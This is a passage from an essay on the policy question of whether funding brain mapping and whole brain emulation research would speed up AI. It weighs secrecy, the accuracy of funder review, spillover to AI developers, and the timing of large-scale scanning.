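A funder could also ask a project not to publish its maps. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, by the critic who debated Byrnes, considers a much more ambitious version, in which one large, well-funded group works in secret until it has a complete human emulation. The critic finds this implausible for such a long and difficult project, because people change jobs and take their knowledge with them, and outsiders may reproduce a result simply because they have heard it is possible.

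A project that only made maps would have less to keep secret. At one byte per image point, the raw images of a mouse brain would take up 500 petabytes, far too much for an employee to carry away. But the finished wiring map could fit on a single hard drive. If every mouse neuron had as many synapses as those in the mapped cubic millimetre, the brain would have about 300 billion synapses, which would take up roughly five terabytes at 16 bytes each.

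Secrecy would also remove much of the benefit. Dai pointed out that keeping research secret is very hard and reduces the good it can do. The maps Marblestone and Payne propose, for example, would do little for AI safety unless people at many organisations could see them.

A compromise would be to publish the maps of the hypothalamus and brainstem and withhold those of the cortex. Researchers would be unable to study drives that depend on what an animal has learned, but would still have the circuits Byrnes cares about most. This would give only modest protection, because anyone with the published methods could map a small piece of cortex, which may be all that an AI company needs.

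### Whether funders can tell which research is safe

The critic's doubts about funders' judgment apply to any policy of this kind, and the critic's own record is an example. In the forum debate, Byrnes brought up a theoretical AI safety paper that the critic had co-written, and the critic agreed that it probably shouldn't have been published.

A careful review may not be enough if few of the proposed projects have low spillover. Suppose that 20 of 100 do, and that a reviewer judges each project correctly 80% of the time. The reviewer will approve 16 of those 20, but also 16 of the other 80, so half of the approved projects will not have low spillover. If 60 of the 100 had low spillover, the same reviewer would approve 48 of them and only eight of the others. The MICrONS map has had no visible effect on AI so far, which is a reason to assume that more than 20 in 100 scanning projects have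 low spillover.

Byrnes replies that a funder still has to examine each argument. He thinks refusing to do so repeats the mistake of people who ignore every warning of catastrophe because earlier ones were wrong. He also recognises that good intentions are a poor guide. He describes a researcher who sincerely believes that developing a new kind of AI will make AI safer, when Byrnes thinks it will only bring powerful AI sooner. The critic accepts that a strong argument can count against the record, but would still give the record considerable weight.

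### Whether safe research would be useful

Research might have low spillover because it achieves little. Sandberg's model, in which scanning seldom holds emulation back, gives this worry some support. The worry applies more strongly to Mennen's suggestion than to Byrnes's. Mennen wanted scanning as a step toward emulation, whereas maps of the steering regions could help people design AI motives even if nobody ever emulated a brain.

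The opposite worry is that a large stock of maps will become too useful to AI developers once a theory of learning arrives. Byrnes could answer that the maps would also help emulation keep pace. But an AI developer could use a fragment of a mouse map immediately, while emulating a person would require a complete human connectome and a great deal of molecular data. The case for scanning therefore rests mainly on Byrnes's view that more maps of the cortex would teach AI developers little, and much less on the hope that emulation would nearly keep pace with AI.

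The effect could also be too small to matter. Djbinder's central estimate is that $100 million of emulation research would speed up AI by less than a day. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) summarises a workshop that Randal Koene, the founder of Carboncopies, opened by suggesting that emulation research might reveal crucial insights that AI developers would otherwise never find. After discussing it, Koene and Sandberg, both emulation researchers, concluded that the findings might not help AI research very much. Wiley gives much the same reason as the 2008 roadmap, that emulation need not depend on understanding the brain's algorithms.

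If they are right, a funder could skip the restrictions and choose whichever project was most useful. Even by the critic's figures, a small benefit could justify shortening a pause in AI by one day. In the forum debate, the critic suggested that shortening a 30-year pause to 28 years would not be worth a 0.1-percentage-point increase in the chance of solving AI alignment, but warned that these numbers might not be serious. If that trade were close to even, a project that shortened the pause by one day would need to raise the chance by only about one seven-thousandth of a percentage point.

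Nobody can estimate such small benefits, or rule out that a project will bring AI forward by far more than a day. The main benefit of restricting a grant is that it reduces the small chance of a breakthrough that brings AI forward by years. This makes the restriction worth some trouble, provided that the grant does not simply free someone else's money for theory.

### Waiting until someone else finds the algorithms

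The critic argues for racing to finish an emulation once someone else has found the brain's algorithms. This suggests another policy, delaying mapping until that happens. A project that could finish quickly would also be easier to keep secret.

A funder who waited for that moment would probably start too late. Scanning a human brain would take about 16,000 microscope-years even with the faster form of expansion microscopy, and Byrnes forecasts at most about two years between the first impressive results and superintelligence. To scan one brain in that time, a project would need 8,000 of these microscopes running continuously, or 95,000 of the fastest electron microscopes. The funder would also have to learn of the discovery promptly, and a company like Flourish would have good commercial reasons to keep it secret.

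The funder could prepare by paying for better microscopes and trained staff while mapping very little cortex. That would shorten the delay, but companies looking for the algorithms could buy the same microscopes. Scanning a human brain in advance and locking the data away would save more time, but the project would have to map the brain during the period when the critic thinks mapping is dangerous.
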